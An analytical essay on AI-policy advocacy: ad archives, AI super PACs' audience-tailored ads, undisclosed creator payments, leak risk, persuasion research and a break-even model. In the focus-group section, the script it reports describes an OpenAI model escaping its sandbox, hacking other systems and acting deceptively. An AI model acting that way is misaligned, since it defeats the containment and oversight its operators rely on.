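Meta's library keeps political ads for seven years. An update to Leathern (2018), *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*, announced that the oldest American ads would start to leave the library on 24 May 2025. In *The disappearing ad library* (2025), Who Targets Me objected that historians and researchers still need them, and expected the oldest British ads to follow that November. Seven years is still a long time for a campaigner, since an ad from the 2026 midterms should remain in the library until 2033, after two more presidential elections.

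In the European Union, the archives have shrunk much faster. New EU rules on political advertising took effect on 10 October 2025 and require platforms to disclose more and get users' consent for some kinds of targeting. Meta and Google stopped accepting political and social issue ads in the EU instead. Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, reported four days later that Google had removed its whole EU political ad archive without warning. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) had said that past election ads would remain publicly accessible. Meta kept its archive but removed details about targeting and daily spending.

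The withdrawal affects AI campaigns directly. Google now refuses EU ads designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process", which would include an appeal to strengthen the AI Act. Meta's list of banned subjects includes the economy, health and security. Campaigners in Europe therefore have to rely more on creators, podcasts and meetings, none of which leaves a comparable archive. As a result, a law meant to make political persuasion more visible may have made some of it harder for critics to see.

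### AI money and two kinds of voter

The best evidence on AI groups whose ads differ by audience comes from the investigative site Bellingcat's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future had given $20 million each to its Democratic vehicle, Think Big, and to another vehicle, American Mission. Think Big praised a candidate in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a candidate in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

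The other side did the same. Public First Action, which wants stricter AI rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, funds Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Their ads also seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on which voters they targeted. None of the four ads Koltai uses as examples mentions AI.

The ads don't mention that both networks exist to influence AI law, and many voters would probably think differently about an ad if they knew that. This omission is more serious than the ads' opposing messages, which don't strictly contradict each other, since one candidate can fight MAGA while another fights for it. Both sides were concealing something, if the test is whether the missing information would change the audience's mind. Leading the Future had the more obvious reason to conceal it, because polls show distrust of AI in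 both parties.

Another Think Big campaign shows how much it can matter when an ad's message is at odds with its funders. Think Big spent more than $4.4 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article. The ads accused Bores of helping immigration agents deport people, because he had once worked for the software company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, is a donor to Leading the Future. A Democrat persuaded by the ads would have had good reason to resent their source.

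Koltai found the ads in Google's archive and traced the money through federal election filings, so both records worked as intended. But the article appeared on 2 November, the day before the election, when the primaries were long over and many people had already voted. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog, collected ads from ten industry groups in *Elections 2026* (2026), but it last updated the collection in June and says it cannot catalogue every digital ad.

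A clearer contradiction comes from the 2024 presidential election. IDJC, a research institute at Syracuse University, describes parallel ads about Kamala Harris and the war in Gaza. In Michigan the ads stressed her support for Israel, apparently to put off Arab and Muslim voters, while in Pennsylvania they stressed her concern for Palestinians to put off Jewish voters. Journalists at 404 Media noticed the ads, but the group that ran them, Building America's Future, was also sending text messages. According to PolitiFact's *Fact-checking Progress 2028*, phone companies share no database of political texts, so outsiders learn about them only when recipients pass them on.

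Ads that do mention AI can cause trouble within a coalition. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First Action's first ad ran in Tennessee and supported two bills by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. One was about children's safety online, and the other, the TRUMP America AI Act, would write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in an order targeting state AI laws. A progressive who wants states to keep regulating AI might question why the group spent money on this ad. Democratic supporters can hardly say that the group hid its Republican side from them, since the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that it has since announced a $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers who back guardrails.

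### The Future of Life Institute's ads

The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the New Orleans meeting, advertised a softer version of its message. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced on 9 February that the institute could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Seven weeks later, Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) reported $1.2 million for North Carolina and described the whole campaign as an $8 million effort. Unless the institute had committed the full sum by then, the second report presented a maximum as the total.

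The two ads, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers, carpenters and children on bicycles. The narration says that tools have always made people stronger but never replaced the people who held them. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, was much blunter in an interview with Cardinal & Pine. He said that the threat was coming "like a freight train", that there was "a year or two" to get a handle on it, and that the risks extended to the whole human race. The institute's declaration also goes further than the ads by including the prohibition on superintelligence.

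An opponent who showed "Hands" beside that prohibition and called the ad a front would have a fairly weak case. Aguirre gave the alarming version to a news site for North Carolinians, whom the ads also addressed, and the declaration's website sends visitors to the ad campaign's site. The institute reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. An advocacy group's own poll deserves some caution, but it suggests that most viewers wouldn't mind learning about the prohibition.

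"Hands" could still be hard to find in a few years. As described, it features no candidate or party, so Google would keep the online version for only a year. Platform libraries don't cover television, where the institute spent some of the money.

### Sponsored creators

Campaigners pay creators because their own channels reach so few people. The YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, drew only a little more than 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. View counts don't measure how many viewers came to agree.

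Sponsored videos carry some risk because the person on screen may not share the sponsor's beliefs. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the opposing view seriously. Someone could present that as proof that ControlAI had hired a sceptic to frighten people. Green's openness about both the sponsorship and his doubt is the best defence, because neither was a secret for viewers to uncover later. The Future of Life Institute also funds creators. It has supported 30 projects, plans to spend $100,000 a month, and publishes the application form on its website.

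Build American AI, on the industry's side, took the opposite approach to disclosure. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) first reported that this offshoot of Leading the Future was preparing a multimillion-dollar ad campaign for federal rather than state regulation. In April 2026 a marketing agency using the group's brief began offering lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. Taylor Lorenz reported on the offer for WIRED, and *The Influence Machine* recounts the details. The agency wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, especially women who posted about family life. One sample script ended by declaring support for "Team USA", and viewers would not have learned who was paying.

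Ad libraries are little help in finding campaigns that pay creators without disclosure. Meta's library shows creators' sponsored posts only if they have a paid partnership label and are still active. But the offer is also a record, and an agency that sends a script to many creators gives a copy even to those who turn it down.

Payment systems can also reveal which posts belong to the same campaign. In November 2026, Model Republic, a site linked to the AI watchdog the Midas Project, published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which followed links in posts by more than 80 influencers on X. Many of the links passed through an intermediate address that seemed to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. The address let the company count each creator's clicks, and it also made it possible to group the posts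 into at least two dozen AI campaigns. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended chip sales to China, while three promoted articles that were cautious about AI.

Most of these posts disclosed no payment. One was labelled as an ad and named Build American AI, which is direct evidence for that post only. The evidence about who paid for the others is circumstantial, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Still, Build American AI appears to have paid for messages to left-leaning families and to followers of right-wing influencers within the same year. If the two groups compared the messages they received, the hidden payments would probably bother them more than any difference between the scripts.

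### Open forums, group chats and local events

An open forum keeps a permanent written record, anyone can access it, and a two-sentence post can be quoted in full. It also has an unusually wide range of speakers. PauseAI had to answer for 34 messages that differed from its own, written by a man who held no position in the group. Forums where specialists talk to one another create a different risk, because outsiders don't know the vocabulary and writers often try out ideas they don't hold.

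A group chat is harder to enter, but every member has a copy of the messages. In March 2025 the US national security adviser, Mike Waltz, accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic to a chat on the messaging app Signal, where senior officials then discussed air strikes on Yemen. Encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but it doesn't control who is in the group. Disappearing messages reduce what a later search can find, but a member can take a screenshot before they disappear.

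Courts can also force people to hand over messages. During the dispute over its change to a for-profit structure, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the AI safety group Encode. According to *The Influence Machine*, the subpoena demanded documents about any communications with Elon Musk, including those about AI safety legislation. OpenAI called this a routine step in litigation. A website that Model Republic connected to consultants in Leading the Future's network also sent Calvin an interview request under a fake byline. An advocate who answered such a request would have unknowingly given an opponent a quotable record.

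Local events usually leave the fewest records. Fifty people in a union hall may have phones, but one of them has to be filming at the right moment and then think the footage is worth posting. The risk rises sharply when a reporter attends, as at the Humans First town hall in Manhattan. At the Frame Fellowship's gathering in Berkeley, the campaigner Jeffrey Ladish described telling strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Drew Spartz, a YouTuber, said that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". The Philadelphia Inquirer printed both remarks for readers on the other side of the country. Ladish's remark is unlikely to do much harm, because he was describing what he already tells the public. Spartz's is riskier, because it describes the audience's feelings as something to work on.

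### Testing three expectations

A natural guess is that opponents expose podcasts most often, that leaked briefings do the most harm, and that almost nobody examines ads even though everyone can see them.

Podcasts are plausibly the most exposed channel, but this is unproven. They score highest for access and amount of material, and the clip that led to Sherman losing a job came from one. But critics of AI safety campaigns have relied at least as much on published writing, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME, Jack Clark's newsletter and Social Change Lab's research. Nobody has counted the podcast appearances that caused no trouble, but there must be thousands, so the chance that any one appearance becomes a scandal is probably small.

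The contrast between OpenAI's papers and the New Orleans meeting suggests that the guess about briefings holds only when the private message differs from the public one, though two cases can't establish a rule. A staff memo or group chat could do just as much damage, since people tend to treat any unguarded remark as sincere.

Bellingcat and Syracuse University both examined the ads of large political groups and found differences between audiences, and the Tech Oversight Project keeps its own collection of the industry's ads. Smaller issue campaigns probably get much less attention. Ads are also less visible than they seem, because ad libraries leave out text messages, unlabelled sponsorship and much of the targeting, and new political ads have largely disappeared from Meta and Google in the EU.

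The ratings below are judgements based on the four questions and a small number of cases. They compare channels with one another and are not estimates of probability.

| Channel | Exposure | Harm if exposed | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | High | Medium | Anyone can search hours of speech and cut a clip, but guests know they are speaking in public | Sherman's clip; no count of harmless appearances |
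| Private briefings | Low with Congress, medium with agencies | High if the private request differs from the public one, otherwise low | Paper usually exists, and the law decides who can demand it | OpenAI's papers in Brussels; the New Orleans meeting |
| Targeted ads | Medium in the US, low in the EU | Medium | Archives preserve the wording but hide much of the targeting | Koltai; IDJC on the Gaza ads |
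| Sponsored creators | Medium | High if someone hid the payment, low if viewers knew | Videos are public, but the link to a sponsor may not be | Model Republic; The Philadelphia Inquirer on ControlAI |
| Open forums | High | Medium | Posts are short and permanent, and strangers' words can attach to the group | PauseAI's chat server |
| Group chats | Low in small groups, higher in large ones | High | Every member has a copy, and unguarded words seem sincere | Mostly by analogy with Amodei's staff memo; *The Influence Machine* on subpoenas |
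| Local events | Low, or high if a reporter attends | Low to medium | Few people film, and speakers mostly change emphasis | The Manhattan town hall; the Berkeley gathering |

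## Whether one message for every audience is better

The advocate with the union and the veterans could avoid much trouble by giving both groups the same talk, but would lose any extra support that separate talks would have won. Experiments on other subjects suggest that this gain is usually small. However, the evidence is better for the simple tailoring that most AI risk advocates do, with one version for the left and another for the right, than for more elaborate kinds.

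### How much tailoring adds

In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) compared broad and individually targeted messages about British climate policy. In March 2025 they asked a nationally representative sample to choose between paired messages that randomly combined different openings, benefits and policies. They assembled the most popular components into one broad message, and used the choices to train a model that predicted which combination each person would like. They then tested both approaches on a separate sample.

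Support for net zero policies was 42% in the control group and 52% among people who saw the broad message. The individually targeted messages did worse than the broad one overall, and beat it only among people who already favoured climate action.

They also found that support fell more among people who saw messages the model predicted they would dislike than it rose among people who saw messages it predicted they would like. This bears directly on leaks, because an opponent who searches the union talk for the line most likely to annoy veterans is choosing a message in much the same way, but without a model.

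However, the broad message worked partly because its policies were popular. It included tax incentives and investment and left out bans and tax rises. AI advocates may lack this advantage, because those who want governments to prohibit superintelligence can't propose tax incentives instead.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities also found that using personal information made persuasion only slightly more effective. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Some models knew the person's initial opinion and reasons, and some also knew details such as age and party. Without this information, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point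 scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model was more persuasive when told to concentrate on information than when told to use moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values. The information instruction made the model 2.29 points more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. The next-best strategy they tried added 1.37 points, so moral reframing added at most that much.

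The figure of 0.43 probably understates what a speaker gains by knowing the audience. Even a model with no personal information could respond to what the person typed, so every conversation involved some tailoring. An advocate addressing a hall of veterans has to guess their objections in advance.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write short messages on four issues. Generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 points and messages tailored to the reader by 4.83, a difference that could be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly better, moving opinion by 11.94 points compared with 7.29. One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 represented each group too simply and so wrote stereotyped arguments. A progressive trying to sound conservative could easily make the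 same mistake.

Hackenburg and Margetts also gave some readers messages tailored to the wrong traits, and these still moved opinion by 3.12 points in the intended direction. This is mildly reassuring about leaks, because it suggests that a message can reach the wrong audience without backfiring. But no opponent had picked these messages to cause offence or presented them as proof that the writer was two-faced.

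Two American studies also suggest that tailoring messages has little benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on immigration and on teachers' political views, with more than 1,800 people in each. Customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one, though the experiments could have missed a difference smaller than two points. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans and found that their persuasiveness varied little between parties, which suggests that a campaigner has little to gain by writing a separate message for each party.

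The main evidence for tailoring messages comes from *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin and colleagues. They tested video ads for an immigration bill and for a universal basic income on more than 23,000 people. They then showed new participants either the ad that worked best overall or the one a model predicted would work best on people like them. According to MIT News, choosing the ad by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Adding traits such as age and moral values brought no further benefit.

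This is close to what the advocate does with the veterans and the union. If the best single talk would move opinion by three points, a 70% improvement would add about two more. But the benefit varied substantially between the two issues and was smaller in a second experiment. Tappin and colleagues also had test results to guide them, and an advocate who guesses what conservatives want to hear shouldn't expect to do as well.

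*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* uses a simulation to estimate that matching ads to personality would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That also looks like a gain of roughly two points, but the simulation is based on how persuasive people said the ads were, which is weaker evidence than a change in their opinions.

The gain may be smaller for AI than for immigration, because the parties' views on AI are closer to begin with. In a July 2026 survey (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026), 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems. These groups may have different reasons for their answers, but most Republicans don't need a special argument to persuade them that AI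 is risky.

Real campaigns also have to get people's attention, which experimenters can largely take for granted. Carnes and Henderson (2025), in *Not Getting the Message on Climate?*, call this a central obstacle to using laboratory messages in the field. A reasonable guess is therefore that tailoring a message about AI risk yields a benefit of half a point to two points, and the upper end probably requires careful testing.

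### One script for four groups

The best sign that a single message about AI risk can work across the political divide comes from focus groups. Engagious held two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

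The successful script began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. It moved on to future dangers, from people using AI to cause a catastrophe to AI threatening humanity on its own. It ended with specific measures, such as government testing, a duty to report incidents, an off switch and tighter export controls on AI chips.

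Participants had already supported the measures in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But the July script relied on warnings from AI executives, which had not convinced conservatives. Engagious replaced those warnings for everyone, rather than finding conservatives a different messenger. The new script used the Hugging Face incident, which few participants had heard of and many found horrifying. It worked with both sides, so conservatives no longer needed a separate version.

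Some differences remained. Conservatives worried more about China getting chips, and they accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. A speaker can prepare for these concerns without writing two talks, because they mostly come up as follow-up questions about the same proposals.

Engagious' findings are encouraging but not conclusive. Focus groups are small and don't represent the population, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. It also changed several parts of the script. For the August version, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing. There was no control group, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came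 from the Hugging Face incident.

Engagious also didn't compare the common script with four tailored ones, so the groups can show that a common message works but not that it works better. No one tested how conservative men would feel about the script after learning that liberal women liked it too. Participants found the opposing "techno-optimistic" script weak, but a well-funded opponent would probably write a better one.

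Using the same script for every audience can also cause embarrassment. Engagious explains that it planned to start with people's current worries and "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks", which a critic could quote as evidence of a trick. Advocates can reply that every listener hears about the catastrophic risks a few minutes later, before anyone asks for their support. An advocate who stopped after the section on children would find the quotation much harder to explain.

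*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* similarly argues for opening with something else. But a speaker controls the order only for people who hear the whole talk. An opponent can start a clip at the word "extinction", so the passage about extinction should include all the evidence for its claim.

### A break-even example

Suppose that tailoring a message wins 1,000 extra supporters (two percentage points of 50,000 people), but a leak would lose 4,000 (0.2 points of two million people). Tailoring then increases expected support only if the chance of a leak is below 1,000 ÷ 4,000, or 25%.

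Now suppose that the leak reaches 400,000 people instead. It costs 800 supporters, which is less than the 1,000 that tailoring won, so tailoring pays even if a leak is certain. Replacing the two points with the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found changes the answer again:

| Extra support from tailoring | People the leak reaches | Supporters gained | Supporters lost in a leak | Tailoring pays if the chance of a leak is |
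|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | below 25% |
| 2 points | 400,000 | 1,000 | 800 | anything up to 100% |
| 0.43 points | 2,000,000 | 215 | 4,000 | below about 5% |
| 0.43 points | 400,000 | 215 | 800 | below about 27% |

Apart from the 0.43, all of these inputs are invented. The loss of 0.2 points is especially uncertain.

Doubling the gain from tailoring has the same effect on the break-even point as halving the harm, so the most important input is the one whose estimate could be wrong by the largest factor. This is probably the number of people a leak reaches. The gain from tailoring plausibly varies about fivefold, from 0.4 to two points, while a clip may get anywhere from 300 to three million views. The number reached should include only people who might have supported the cause.

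An opponent can clip a common message too, so the comparison should include that risk. Suppose a tailored message has a 30% chance of leaking and a common one has a 10% chance, and either leak would lose 4,000 supporters. The tailored message wins 1,000 extra people and loses an average of 1,200, a net loss of 200. The common message loses an average of 400, so tailoring is still better, even though 30% is above the break-even point in the simple example. But a clip of the common message would contain nothing the veterans hadn't already heard. If it therefore lost only 1,000 supporters, the average loss would be 100 and the common message would be better.

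The 25% threshold also depends on how quickly the gain from tailoring and the harm from a leak fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the gain faded to 40% of its original size while the harm lasted, the threshold would fall to 10%. If both faded at the same rate, it wouldn't change.

The calculation also treats all supporters as equal, so it is little use to a campaign that needs one senator's vote.

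### Ways to limit the harm

The easiest precaution is to make the same claims to everyone and vary only the emphasis. The advocate could spend most of the veterans' talk on national security, but add that a few companies are also gaining too much power. The union would hear the same two claims in different proportions. This keeps much of the benefit of tailoring, and a veteran who later sees the union clip will recognise the argument. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* objects to people who promote whatever argument is working at the moment, and this approach also meets that objection.

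Using different messengers lets people speak from their own convictions. A retired officer can talk about national security without contradicting a union organiser who talks about jobs. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that publishes a free messaging toolkit and trains trusted speakers to use it. A public toolkit can't leak, although critics can still quote it. The training needs to be open too, because veterans who trusted the officer as one of their own may feel deceived if they learn from an opponent that an AI safety group supplied the arguments.

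Publishing a full transcript gives opponents more to search, but it also lets journalists and supporters check an excerpt against the original. Checking helps the speaker only if the excerpt is misleading, as Mitt Romney found. Publishing therefore makes most sense for events that someone in the audience is likely to film anyway, and little sense for a closed briefing on biological weapons, where the details could be dangerous.

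Disclosing funders and partners in advance seems to weaken persuasion less than campaigners might fear. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added pop-up warnings to political ads matched to people's personalities, but the matched ads kept their advantage. People may still like the campaign less, even when its ads persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that outreach meant to persuade raised people's sense of threat to their freedom by about half a standard deviation in both the United States and Britain. It also increased their desire to avoid the campaign in future by 0.25 standard deviations in the United States and 0.36 in Britain.

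Neither experiment tested disclosing an awkward ally, but people who object to an ally would probably be angrier to learn of it six months later from an opponent. Disclosure doesn't prevent hostile coverage, since the study that Nadel had proposed in public still drew it, but it lets an organisation prove that it has hidden nothing.

A public reply to a circulating clip makes sense if the clip is false or has reached many people whose support the advocate needs. Otherwise a reply may do more harm than good. Suppose that 20,000 people have seen the union clip, nearly all of them committed opponents, and the advocate has 100,000 followers. A public reply would introduce the clip to far more potential supporters than had already seen it. The advocate would do better to phone the veterans' group that hosted the talk and stay out of the opponent's comment section.

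If the clip is accurate, the advocate can reply, "Yes, I told them that, and I'd tell you the same," provided it is true.

### Does a safe message have to be vague?

A message that nobody could use against its speaker may be too vague to be worth giving. Almost everyone, including the companies that oppose new rules, can agree that AI should be developed responsibly, so listeners who hear this don't learn what to support. An advocate who fears that any remark could be clipped and used against them may end up speaking this vaguely all the time.

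The successful common messages were specific, though. In the British climate study, Sorace and colleagues found that respondents chose more than 55% of the messages containing a pledge to invest £5 billion a year in cleaner fuels and low-emission vehicles. The conservatives in the focus groups preferred specific measures to regulation in general. Large majorities of both parties want an off switch, which is also a specific demand.

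An advocate can word a message differently for each audience and still be consistent. For example, the advocate can tell veterans that an enemy could steal an untested model and tell union members that an employer could impose one on them, while asking both groups to support the same law on testing.

Careful wording won't help when audiences want incompatible things. Some conservatives want one federal law to override state laws, and many progressives want states to keep writing their own. Engagious' script offered a compromise that would let states pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing, but supporters of a single national standard might reject even that. The advocate then has to choose a position and will lose some of the audience.
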